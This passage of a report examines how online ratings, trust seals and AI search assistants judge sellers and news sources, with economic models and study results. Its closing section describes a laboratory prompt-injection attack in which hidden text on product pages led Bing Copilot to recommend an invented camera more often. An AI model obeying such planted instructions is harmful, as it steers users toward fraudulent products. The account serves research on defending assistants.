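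Suppose, for illustration, that a million people ask AI advisors where to buy a certain kind of shoe while an attack lasts, and 30% of them use the same advisor. The attack works on 20% of their questions, and a tenth of the users who get the bad advice buy the shoes, so 2% of the advisor's users are fooled. If the fraudster makes £50 from each victim, the attack brings in 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 × £50 = £300,000. If it costs £40,000, it is profitable. If ten advisors had 3% of the users each, an attack on any one of them would bring in only £30,000 and would lose money at the same cost.

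This is the strongest argument that a dominant advisor attracts attacks, but it holds only if each of the ten smaller advisors needs a separate attack. If they all rely on the same retrieved pages, the attacker can pay £40,000 once, fool all ten and again collect £300,000.

The argument also assumes that a large advisor costs no more to fool than a small one. A company with 30% of the users has more reason to pay for defences and more money to do so. If those defences raised the cost of the attack to £400,000, the large advisor would be safer. Concentration therefore helps attackers only if the cost of an attack rises more slowly than the advisor's share of users.

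Detecting an attack quickly protects users in the same way as a smaller share does, because fewer people ask while the attack lasts. If the £300,000 came in evenly over 30 days, removing the bad shop after three days would leave the fraudster with £30,000, less than the attack cost. The operator can remove the shop for all its users at once, whereas a shopper who discovers a fake shop can only warn a few friends or post a review.

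Average accuracy is a poor guide to any of these figures. In the cascade model the AI is wrong at random, so an AI with 80% accuracy is equally reliable on every story. A fraudster targets only the questions that bring in money, and the assistant could be wrong about nearly all of those while its overall accuracy hardly changed. The error rate for the shoppers an attacker targets could therefore be far higher than the 20% in the cascade example.

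Attackers who aren't seeking profit, such as a government that wants people to distrust a newspaper or a company that wants to ruin a rival, may accept losses that would deter a fraudster. The advisor's own operator can change a verdict with one line in the instructions, and it only has to fool its users. This costs the operator almost nothing unless it is discovered, so only the law, the company's ethics or its fear of losing customers can restrain it.

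## The record of online ratings and trust seals before AI assistants

Online marketplaces and certification companies published verdicts on sellers and websites for more than twenty years before people began asking AI assistants for them. Researchers have compared some of these verdicts with what sellers and sites did. The best evidence concerns eBay's feedback scores, Amazon's star ratings and the TRUSTe privacy seal. All three made sellers or sites look better than they were, though for different reasons.

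### eBay and the fear of retaliation

In 2007 about 84 million people traded $60 billion worth of goods on eBay, mostly with strangers. The buyer paid first and had to trust the seller to send what the listing described. Afterwards each could give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating, and eBay published every rating immediately. A trader's feedback score was the number of partners who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

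Because ratings appeared immediately, a seller could retaliate against a buyer who left a negative one. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 transactions from seven countries. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.35 when the seller rated first and 0.88 when the seller rated second, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Sellers who retaliated typically did so within a day. Retaliation could hurt buyers because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score.

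Open retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating, but the threat of it affected many more trades because unhappy buyers learned to say nothing or to wait until the seller had rated them. In one sample of 742,829 users, two-thirds had a perfect record. Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, yet only 1.4% of the ratings that buyers left on eBay's US site were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. The 21% estimate relies on several statistical assumptions and on data from rare-coin auctions, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for the scores to be accurate.

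eBay considered two repairs. It could hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed, or it could give buyers an additional rating that sellers could neither trace nor return. Both carried a risk, because reciprocity also did some good. Sellers often promised a positive rating in exchange for one, and this got many successful trades into the record. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, had begun hiding ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings.

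Bolton and colleagues tested both repairs with 192 students, who traded in a simulated auction for 60 rounds. In each round three buyers bid for one seller's good, and each buyer had a private value v for it of between 100 and 300 points. The winner paid a price p, and the seller then chose a quality q between 0 and 1. Their earnings were

seller: p − 100q; buyer: qv − p.

Perfect quality cost the seller 100 points and was worth at least that much to the buyer, so honest trade was good for the pair. But a seller who cared only about the current sale would choose a quality of zero. A selfish seller had a reason to do better only because ratings affected later bids.

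Under eBay's old rules, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The additional buyer rating raised those gains by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised them by 16%, which could have been chance, and reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from 80% to 68%. Both changes made a good score more informative. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering quality of at least 0.9 under the old rules and about an 80% chance under either new system. Buyers in this experiment had no way to cheat, so sellers' ratings of them could only be rewards or revenge. That makes the cause clear, but the experiment leaves out the false complaints that some real eBay buyers made.

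eBay chose the additional rating and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Most sellers still had a perfect score under the old system, but very few had a perfect average under the new one. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings also left an open positive rating, presumably to stay out of trouble. Sellers retaliated against 47% of the very dissatisfied buyers who left an open negative rating, and against 0.4% of those who hid their low marks behind a positive one.

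Bolton and colleagues also report that sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell their goods, and those with poor ones less likely. The researchers advised eBay on the redesign, and eBay asked them to keep the figures behind this finding confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Research on a further change in 2008, which stopped sellers from retaliating, is consistent with this finding. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that poorly rated sellers tended to get better ratings afterwards, although they still lagged behind the others. Saeedi found that the marketplace's overall quality improved.

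The repairs did not stop scores from bunching at the top. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the average eBay trader had 99.3% positive feedback and the median trader had 100%, according to a chapter by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels in *Engineering cooperation*. Another cause, according to the chapter, is that people with a mildly bad experience often leave no feedback, perhaps because they are unsure whose fault it was. Anyone who reads these scores, including an AI assistant, needs to know that a seller with 98% positive feedback is below average, even though the score sounds excellent.

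### Amazon and the market for bought reviews

On Amazon, the main problem was positive reviews that sellers had paid for. Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed sellers recruiting the reviewers. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers offered to refund people who bought a product and left a five-star review. About 15% of the products also came with a payment averaging about $6. On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 of these groups, with an average of 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several.

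Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants working for Sherry He and colleagues identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales on Amazon. Few of the products were new or had a poor reputation. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and the median product already had 45 reviews. Some of those ratings may have come from earlier review-buying campaigns that the research assistants did not see.

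A little arithmetic explains why sellers did this. Let λ be the share of the price that remains after the cost of making the product. When a seller refunds the price, the seller loses the production cost, sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. With a commission of 8%, these come to about 1.175 − λ of the price. An ordinary sale earns the seller λ − 0.08 of the price. The number of extra sales needed to pay for one bought review is therefore

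(1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08).

A seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make needs 2.4 sales to recover the cost of a bought review. For a better-made product that sells for the same price but costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Bought reviews are therefore a better investment for the seller of the worse product, which is a form of adverse selection.

Each review of the cheaper product costs the seller about $19. At that price, the 104 false ratings that lifted a 3.2-star shop to 4.5 in the earlier example would cost about $2,000, which about 250 extra sales would cover. He et al. expect fake attacks on competitors to be much rarer, because the attacker must pay the full price of the rival's product and shares the benefit with all the other sellers. The second reason seems stronger, since seven one-star ratings at $25 each would cost $175 and can do real damage to a shop with only 40 ratings.

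Once a campaign to buy reviews began, the products received nearly twice as many reviews a week, and the average new rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, then fell after the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. But the products also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for at least two months after the campaigns ended. An assistant that starts from the top search results could therefore keep favouring a product after its bought ratings no longer influence shoppers.

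Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising during the same weeks, so the rise in sales alone does not show that the reviews caused it. In March 2020, however, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, which spoiled the campaigns of 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers at about that time. Those products' sales rank got worse by about 22%, while the rank of the other products improved by about 16%. The 74 products were older and had more reviews to begin with, so He and colleagues matched the two groups on these traits before comparing them. The comparison is good evidence that bought reviews increase sales, although 74 products are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

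After the fake-review campaigns on Amazon ended, products' ratings fell below their starting level and one-star reviews became more common. Some economists had suggested that fake reviews might be fairly harmless, because makers of good but unknown products gain the most from being noticed and so have the most reason to buy reviews, as they do to advertise. If that were the case, ratings should have held up. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign began, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after it ended. Customers complained about product quality more in these reviews than in other one-star reviews. They may have marked some products down only because the inflated average had raised their hopes, but even then they had probably paid too much or passed over something better.

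Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all the reviews on these products and mostly seems to have picked the right ones, but it acted too slowly to prevent the harm. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six. The deleted reviews were longer than the others and had nearly twice as many photos, and 98% of them carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label. Shoppers tend to take such features as signs of an honest review, and a language model that learned from what people write about spotting fakes may well do the same.

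In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized a rule banning fake reviews and reviews by company insiders who hide their connection. The rule also bars companies from presenting websites they control as independent sources of reviews, which can create a false appearance of consensus, and from using threats to remove negative reviews, according to *Early Reviews Are In* (2026), a summary by the law firm BCLP. The FTC can take violations straight to federal court, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

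The rule took effect in October 2024, but the FTC took its first public step to enforce it only on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Patterson, Remick and Kay, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, 2026). The letters concerned practices such as paying employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. By then the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one lawsuit, against Growth Cave, and that case was mainly about false promises of earnings (DLA Piper, 2025). In August 2026, KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still described the letters as the agency's first coordinated sweep and noted that they are not findings of liability.

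The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of having to pay it. If one fake review in a thousand led to the maximum fine, the expected cost of each would rise by $53, nearly three times the $19 that the seller of the $25 product pays. But ten letters in more than a year is very few compared with the thousands of requests that sellers posted each day in the Facebook groups of 2020. The rule may also have little force against many of the sellers in the Amazon study. In that study, He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

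### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

A trust seal is a badge that a certification company lets a website display, often next to a sign-up form or at the checkout. In the early 2000s the best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. The FTC had endorsed seals in 1999 as an alternative to detailed privacy regulation, so it mattered whether they worked.

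In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the member lists of TRUSTe and a smaller competitor, BBBOnline, with safety data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites and entered a new email address in each form it found, so the company could count the junk mail each form produced. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Edelman covered about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

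| Sites | Trustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites, so Goldman's ratio for the seal is roughly 0.45. A ratio below 1 means that the endorsement should make a visitor trust the site less. A visitor to one of these sites should have put the odds that it was trustworthy at about 39 to 1 before noticing the seal and about 17 to 1 after. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were still trustworthy, which may be why so few people noticed the problem.

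Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. A famous retailer gains little from a badge, while a site that visitors have reason to doubt may gain a lot. A careful certifier would refuse the second kind of site, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports and users' complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not conclude that any of them required a member to change its practices. By one count, it revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from sites it turned away, so stricter standards would have cost it money in the short run.

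If customers could see that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it, and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, so a certifier can rely for years on the reputation of its first members. TRUSTe's membership history fits this. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 2.2% of members a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers the whole membership, including less popular sites. The comparison over time relies on the assumption that sites which behaved badly in 2006 had always done so.

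BBBOnline charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year, so the fee cannot be the whole explanation for TRUSTe's failure. BBBOnline may have done better because of how it checked applicants. It required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. This process was slow. BBBOnline reported only 631 certificates in all and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its better result could also easily be luck, since three of its 287 sites were found untrustworthy and the normal rate would have produced about seven. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnline's advantage disappeared, while TRUSTe's disadvantage shrank but remained.

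In a published reply to an early version of the paper, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It said that two of four sites Edelman had criticized by name had left the programme, and that a third had appeared on its member list because of a database error. It admitted that, as an accreditation programme, it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

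The reply's point about what the seal meant is fair. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as long as its privacy policy allowed it. One of the four sites, Maxmoolah, sent 485 a week in a test. The seal certified that a site followed its own policy, but visitors took it to mean that the site was safe. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had kept its seal for more than 13 months and should never have had one. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so both sides had a stake in the argument. His counts are public, though, and a reader who distrusts SiteAdvisor's tests can still ask why TRUSTe's members failed them so often.

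In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly re-check it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The case supports the complaint that TRUSTe checked too little, but it does not confirm that certified sites were worse than others, because it concerned broken promises about procedure.

### What the older raters suggest about AI advisors

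The interests of whoever pays a rater affect its standards but do not determine them, as BBBOnline shows. Amazon has mixed interests because it earns a commission of 8% or 15% on most sales, including those that produce fake reviews, but loses if shoppers stop trusting its star ratings. An AI company funded by subscriptions is in a similar position to a magazine that tests products for its readers. If the company starts taking a share of each purchase, it will have the conflict of interest that Schneier warns about.

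Evidence also differs in how much it costs to fake. An eBay rating required a transaction, and a bought Amazon review of a $25 product cost about $19, but applicants for TRUSTe's seal could just give false answers about themselves. An AI advisor that reads the open web is closer to TRUSTe's position, since anyone can put up a page praising a shop for almost nothing. Reviews from confirmed buyers would be safer evidence because a fraudster would have to spend some money to fake them.

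Raters improve faster when they learn of their mistakes and face consequences for them. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnline disclaimed liability for its listings, so a person who trusted a bad site had little claim against either. On Amazon, disappointed customers posted one-star reviews on the same page as the paid reviews, which lowered the product's rating. A shopper who loses money after following an AI assistant's advice will probably complain to the shop or the bank, and the assistant's developer may never find out. An agent that makes the purchase itself could find out more easily, because it has the receipt and could ask a few weeks later whether the goods had arrived.

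Outsiders could measure these failures only because they had a second source of information. eBay had its detailed ratings, He and colleagues had the Facebook groups, and Edelman had SiteAdvisor, which ordinary users could have consulted too. Edelman's method also needed TRUSTe's published list of every site it vouched for. No such list exists for an AI assistant, because it forms its verdict when somebody asks and may give a different one the next day. An auditor has to ask it thousands of questions, which may not resemble the ones people ask.

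The comparison is unfair to AI assistants in one important respect, because they can read the reviews and look into the seller, whereas a star rating is an average and a seal is either present or absent. After the Amazon campaigns ended, the most useful evidence was the run of recent one-star reviews about poor quality, which lower an overall average only slowly. An assistant that read the latest reviews first could have warned shoppers earlier. During the campaigns, reading the reviews would have helped less because the sellers had paid for convincing ones. The assistant would have needed other evidence, such as complaints about the seller's other products.

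Assistants might also make careful checking practical for many more sites. BBBOnline's scrutiny was too slow to cover more than a few hundred, while an assistant can quickly check any shop a user mentions. But BBBOnline had a network of local evaluators who were close to the businesses they assessed. An assistant can use only online information, much of which comes from the shop itself.

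## Tests of how models rate sources when nobody is attacking them

An assistant's quick checks are useful only if it can tell good sources from bad ones. Researchers have tested this mainly on news outlets, because professional raters have already graded thousands of them and the models' answers can be compared with those grades. However, people dispute the grades.

### Rating sites from their names

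The best-known audit, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The paper was last revised in February 2025, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. Yang and Menczer gave each model only the web address of a news site and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model did not recognize the site. They did this for 7,523 sites and compared the scores with a composite of six sets of expert ratings, including those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, organizations whose staff grade news outlets.

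The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average correlation was 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with one another. Model size made little difference to accuracy, and o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, matched the experts less well than OpenAI's ordinary models did.

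Within each company's range, larger models more often declined to rate a site they knew little about, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models tended to answer anyway and make mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Refusing is better than inventing a score, but people need more help with obscure sites than with well-known ones like Reuters, and those are the sites that larger models were most likely to decline to rate.

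Yang and Menczer also tested the models' ratings for political bias, using 2,683 sites whose American audiences had a known partisan balance. They subtracted the experts' score from the model's, so that a model would not look biased merely for repeating the experts' view. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the bias, while telling it to answer as an Independent mostly removed it and made the ratings agree slightly better with the experts'. Because the bias shifts so easily, it could become a problem in an assistant that remembers its user's politics.

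### What a second assistant adds

The two correlations suggest that asking a second assistant to check the first one's verdict helps much less than it seems to. If each model differed from the experts in its own way, two models that each correlate with the experts at 0.50 would correlate with each other at 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The actual correlation between models was 0.79, so their ratings must have a lot in common that the experts' ratings lack.

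The cost of this can be worked out. If each of k models correlates with the experts at r, and with each other model at c, the average of their rankings correlates with the experts at

r / √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k).

| Models averaged | Correlation with experts if c = 0.79, as in the audit | If c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Asking all nine models is therefore barely better than asking one. For the same reason, if members of a crowd used different assistants, their verdicts would vary far less than the separate verdicts in Lu and colleagues' simulation. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because their makers trained them on much of the same text. The models' explanations for their scores fit this suspicion, since they mostly repeated what is commonly written about an outlet.

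The models might also agree with one another because they are right and the experts are wrong. If that explained all of their agreement, each model's ranking would have to correlate with the sites' true reliability at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.79), and the experts' ranking at only 0.56 (0.50/0.89). A correlation that low is hard to believe for an expert composite whose six parts largely agree. But experts can share errors too, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

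### What the ratings rest on

A test that gives a model only a site's name measures what the model remembers of the site's reputation. It does not show how well an assistant would judge the site after opening it, when it could look for named authors, an owner or a corrections policy. It also does not show which pages the assistant would cite or how much it would believe them.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, asked them to rate each site as reliable or unreliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rated 32% and 35% of them as unreliable.

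Such false alarms matter more when unreliable sites are rarer than in the test, where they made up nearly half of the sites. Suppose a reader asks about 1,000 sites, of which 100 are unreliable, and the model flags 90 of those but also 32% of the 900 reliable ones. About three in four of its warnings (288 of 378) would be about reliable sites. Its approvals would be more accurate, because only 10 of the 622 sites it passed would be unreliable.

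Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues think the models learned to associate certain political language with misinformation and then applied the association too widely. The models also listed the words on each page that had supposedly decided their verdict. These lists often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for rejected sites, and "local news" for accepted ones. The lists are only indirect evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the verdict.

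When Loru and colleagues gave the models only a site's address, without its homepage, Gemini's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78. GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the models' apparent skill at reading a homepage therefore didn't depend on seeing it. Loru and colleagues call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The term is a little harsh, because reputation is real evidence, and someone who knows the BBC's record doesn't need to study its homepage. But a remembered reputation doesn't help with a new site, and it can mislead when an old site has changed owners.

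Ordinary people did not do better. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers in Rome and a team of Gemini agents judge Italian news sites by the same fixed procedure. On the 27 sites that both groups could open, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. Like professional fact-checkers, the agents prioritized whether a site disclosed its owner, while the volunteers usually ranked that near the bottom and paid more attention to tone and writing style. With so few sites, the study is better evidence of what each group looks for than of how often either is right.

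Models can also read a page as an image. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of identical articles under the mastheads of eight newspapers and broadcasters, then asked the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each showed a credible news source. Counting only "yes" and "no" answers, the model's probability of answering "yes" ranged from over 99% for *The New York Times* to about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. The model also tended to go by a respected masthead even when Liao and Cao had rewritten the article to include warning signs. They regard this as a failure to weigh the evidence on the page, but they had asked about the source, not the article, and the masthead is arguably better evidence about the source.

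Models have some ability to judge claims themselves. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three small, older models rated 490 false claims from fact-checking sites and 466 news items from AP News and NPR. All three gave the news higher credibility scores in every topic. This is a fairly easy test, since rumours and news reports differ in style as well as truth, and some of the fact-checks may have been in the models' training data.

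### Whose ratings count as correct

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with professional raters. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) also compared models with ordinary readers. They sent 22,560 prompts about 27 American and 20 German outlets to three models that anyone can download. They compared the answers with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and with surveys that report each political camp's views separately. The table gives the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

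| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

Republicans tended to rank outlets lower when the experts rated them highly, but the correlation was moderate (−0.47) and, with only 27 outlets, narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. In Germany, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of readers who broadly agree with the mainstream media and −0.08 with those of readers who reject it. If Republicans or Germans who reject the mainstream media ask a model about a newspaper, they will probably think its answer is wrong, and showing them that it matches the experts' ratings will not persuade them.

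Neves and colleagues suggest that models may only appear to lean left because their ratings are close to those of experts, which are also closer to the ratings of left-leaning readers. This may explain part of the apparent lean, but it can't explain all of it. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' scores before measuring lean, and Loru and colleagues counted only departures from NewsGuard's verdicts. Both still found that models treated right-leaning outlets worse.

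The disagreement among readers does not show that the experts are biased, either. When Neves and colleagues pooled all American respondents, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which each side's ratings followed its politics but the two sides' combined ratings matched the experts' well. The experts' methods do have weaknesses. Media Bias/Fact Check designed its political scale for the two-party United States, so the scale may fit German newspapers badly. NewsGuard gives credit for practices such as publishing corrections and naming owners. These are easier to check than the truth of every article, but a site can follow them and still mislead.

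The three models matched the experts much better than Yang and Menczer's nine did, possibly because they had already seen the experts' ratings. The evidence is mixed. GPT-oss named at least one ratings organization in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so a few times, but Mixtral never did and still had the highest correlation for American outlets. A model that has memorized Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings can still be useful to someone asking about an outlet it rates, but the model's test score would be weak evidence of how it judges outlets that nobody has rated.

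Models also gave varying answers to the same question. Neves and colleagues asked each question ten times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Mixtral gave its most common answer 98% of the time, Llama 95% and GPT-oss 87%. GPT-oss also sometimes refused to answer, more often in German than in English.

### When two sources disagree

An assistant usually has to judge sources when it is answering a question and finds two pages that contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 downloadable models handle such conflicts, using invented facts so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. In each test, a model saw two tables about a made-up person, building or company that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Schuster and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose each answer, then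 attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change.

Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues added the option of saying that the question could not be answered, most models still usually chose an answer, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

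When the same social media account's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, the models switched from favoring the government's version to favoring the account's. Their support shifted by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as the 34 points when the two copies came from different accounts. When a single table carried both accounts' names, support shifted by only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version.

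By Goldman's reasoning, the models got this backwards. A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, while a second account might add some, whether or not its table appears separately. The models responded to the amount of text and hardly at all to the number of accounts. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Software could have deleted the duplicate table in this experiment, but that is harder on the web, where copies of a claim rarely use identical words.

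*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test of 13 models, including GPT-5, using real news outlets. Each model answered a numerical question, was told that a news site gave a particular figure, and answered again. A model that judged sources well would move further towards a reliable site's figure than an unreliable one's. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models did so at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

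A model may therefore be able to rate a newspaper when asked but fail to use that rating when it evaluates the newspaper's claim. Asking the model to rate the source first was one of the simple instructions that helped. These results are compatible with Schuster and colleagues' because a government registry and an anonymous account differ more than two news sites do. Both experiments left out much of what a search assistant normally sees, including the article around the claim.

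### Choosing among real search results

Models' choices can also differ from the preferences they state. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that how closely they matched varied widely. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model stated the opposite of the preference it had acted on. Asking an assistant which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to learn which ones it favors in practice.

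Khan and colleagues also had models choose among three real articles, from the left, centre and right, on each of 3,855 news events. Showing or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices considerably. Most models would choose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so part of the lean in their selections came from the label rather than the content. Telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the lean. Some of the preferences were sensible, however. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision.

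*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested 12, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash, but none from Anthropic. The models searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers and chose from what they found. Song and colleagues compared results that met the same requirements, and reran each list in every rotation so that no site gained from being near the top.

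Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. For ten of the 12 most common sites, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Yang and Menczer found similar agreement in older models' ratings of news sources, so the pattern also appears in newer models' shopping choices.

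These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the typical model picked the worse one 68% of the time. It picked the worse one 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

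Some of these choices are defensible. Song and colleagues judged the results by their titles and short extracts, which may not mention delivery or refunds, and a cautious shopper might give up a feature to buy from a shop with a known name. That reasoning better justifies choosing Walmart over an unknown shop than choosing Booking.com over Expedia. The name itself also affected the choices, since the same item did better under a preferred site's name in every model and all three kinds of search.

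Hiding the names weakened the preferences, but it would also remove a clue that can protect shoppers from fraud. Song and colleagues found two less drastic remedies, which were to supply details missing from a listing and to add a prompt that countered the model's assumptions about the site. The prompt may have worked better than Khan and colleagues' general request for fairness because it targeted the model's specific habit of filling gaps in a listing with what it expects of the seller. A little-known shop that omits its delivery time may lose a sale that Walmart would have won with the same omission.

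## Laboratory attacks on assistants that search the web

The tests described so far had no attacker. In a laboratory attack, researchers write false pages, add them to the search results an assistant reads, and count how often the assistant gives the advice an attacker would want. Most of these experiments use saved search results so that real shoppers never see the false pages.

Many early attacks relied on prompt injection. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested the commercial search assistants Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They put up 50 web pages for invented products and, on some of them, hid instructions to the assistant in text that a human visitor would not notice. When Bing had to choose between an invented camera and real ones from makers such as Nikon, it recommended the invented camera 34%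 of the time without the hidden text and 59% with it, slightly more often than it recommended the real ones.

The attack also hurt rivals. Bing had always recommended both of two similar fictitious cameras, but when one camera's page contained hidden instructions, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Each seller gained by attacking regardless of what its competitors did, but when all of them attacked, they all received fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks at once.

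### The SearchGEO experiment

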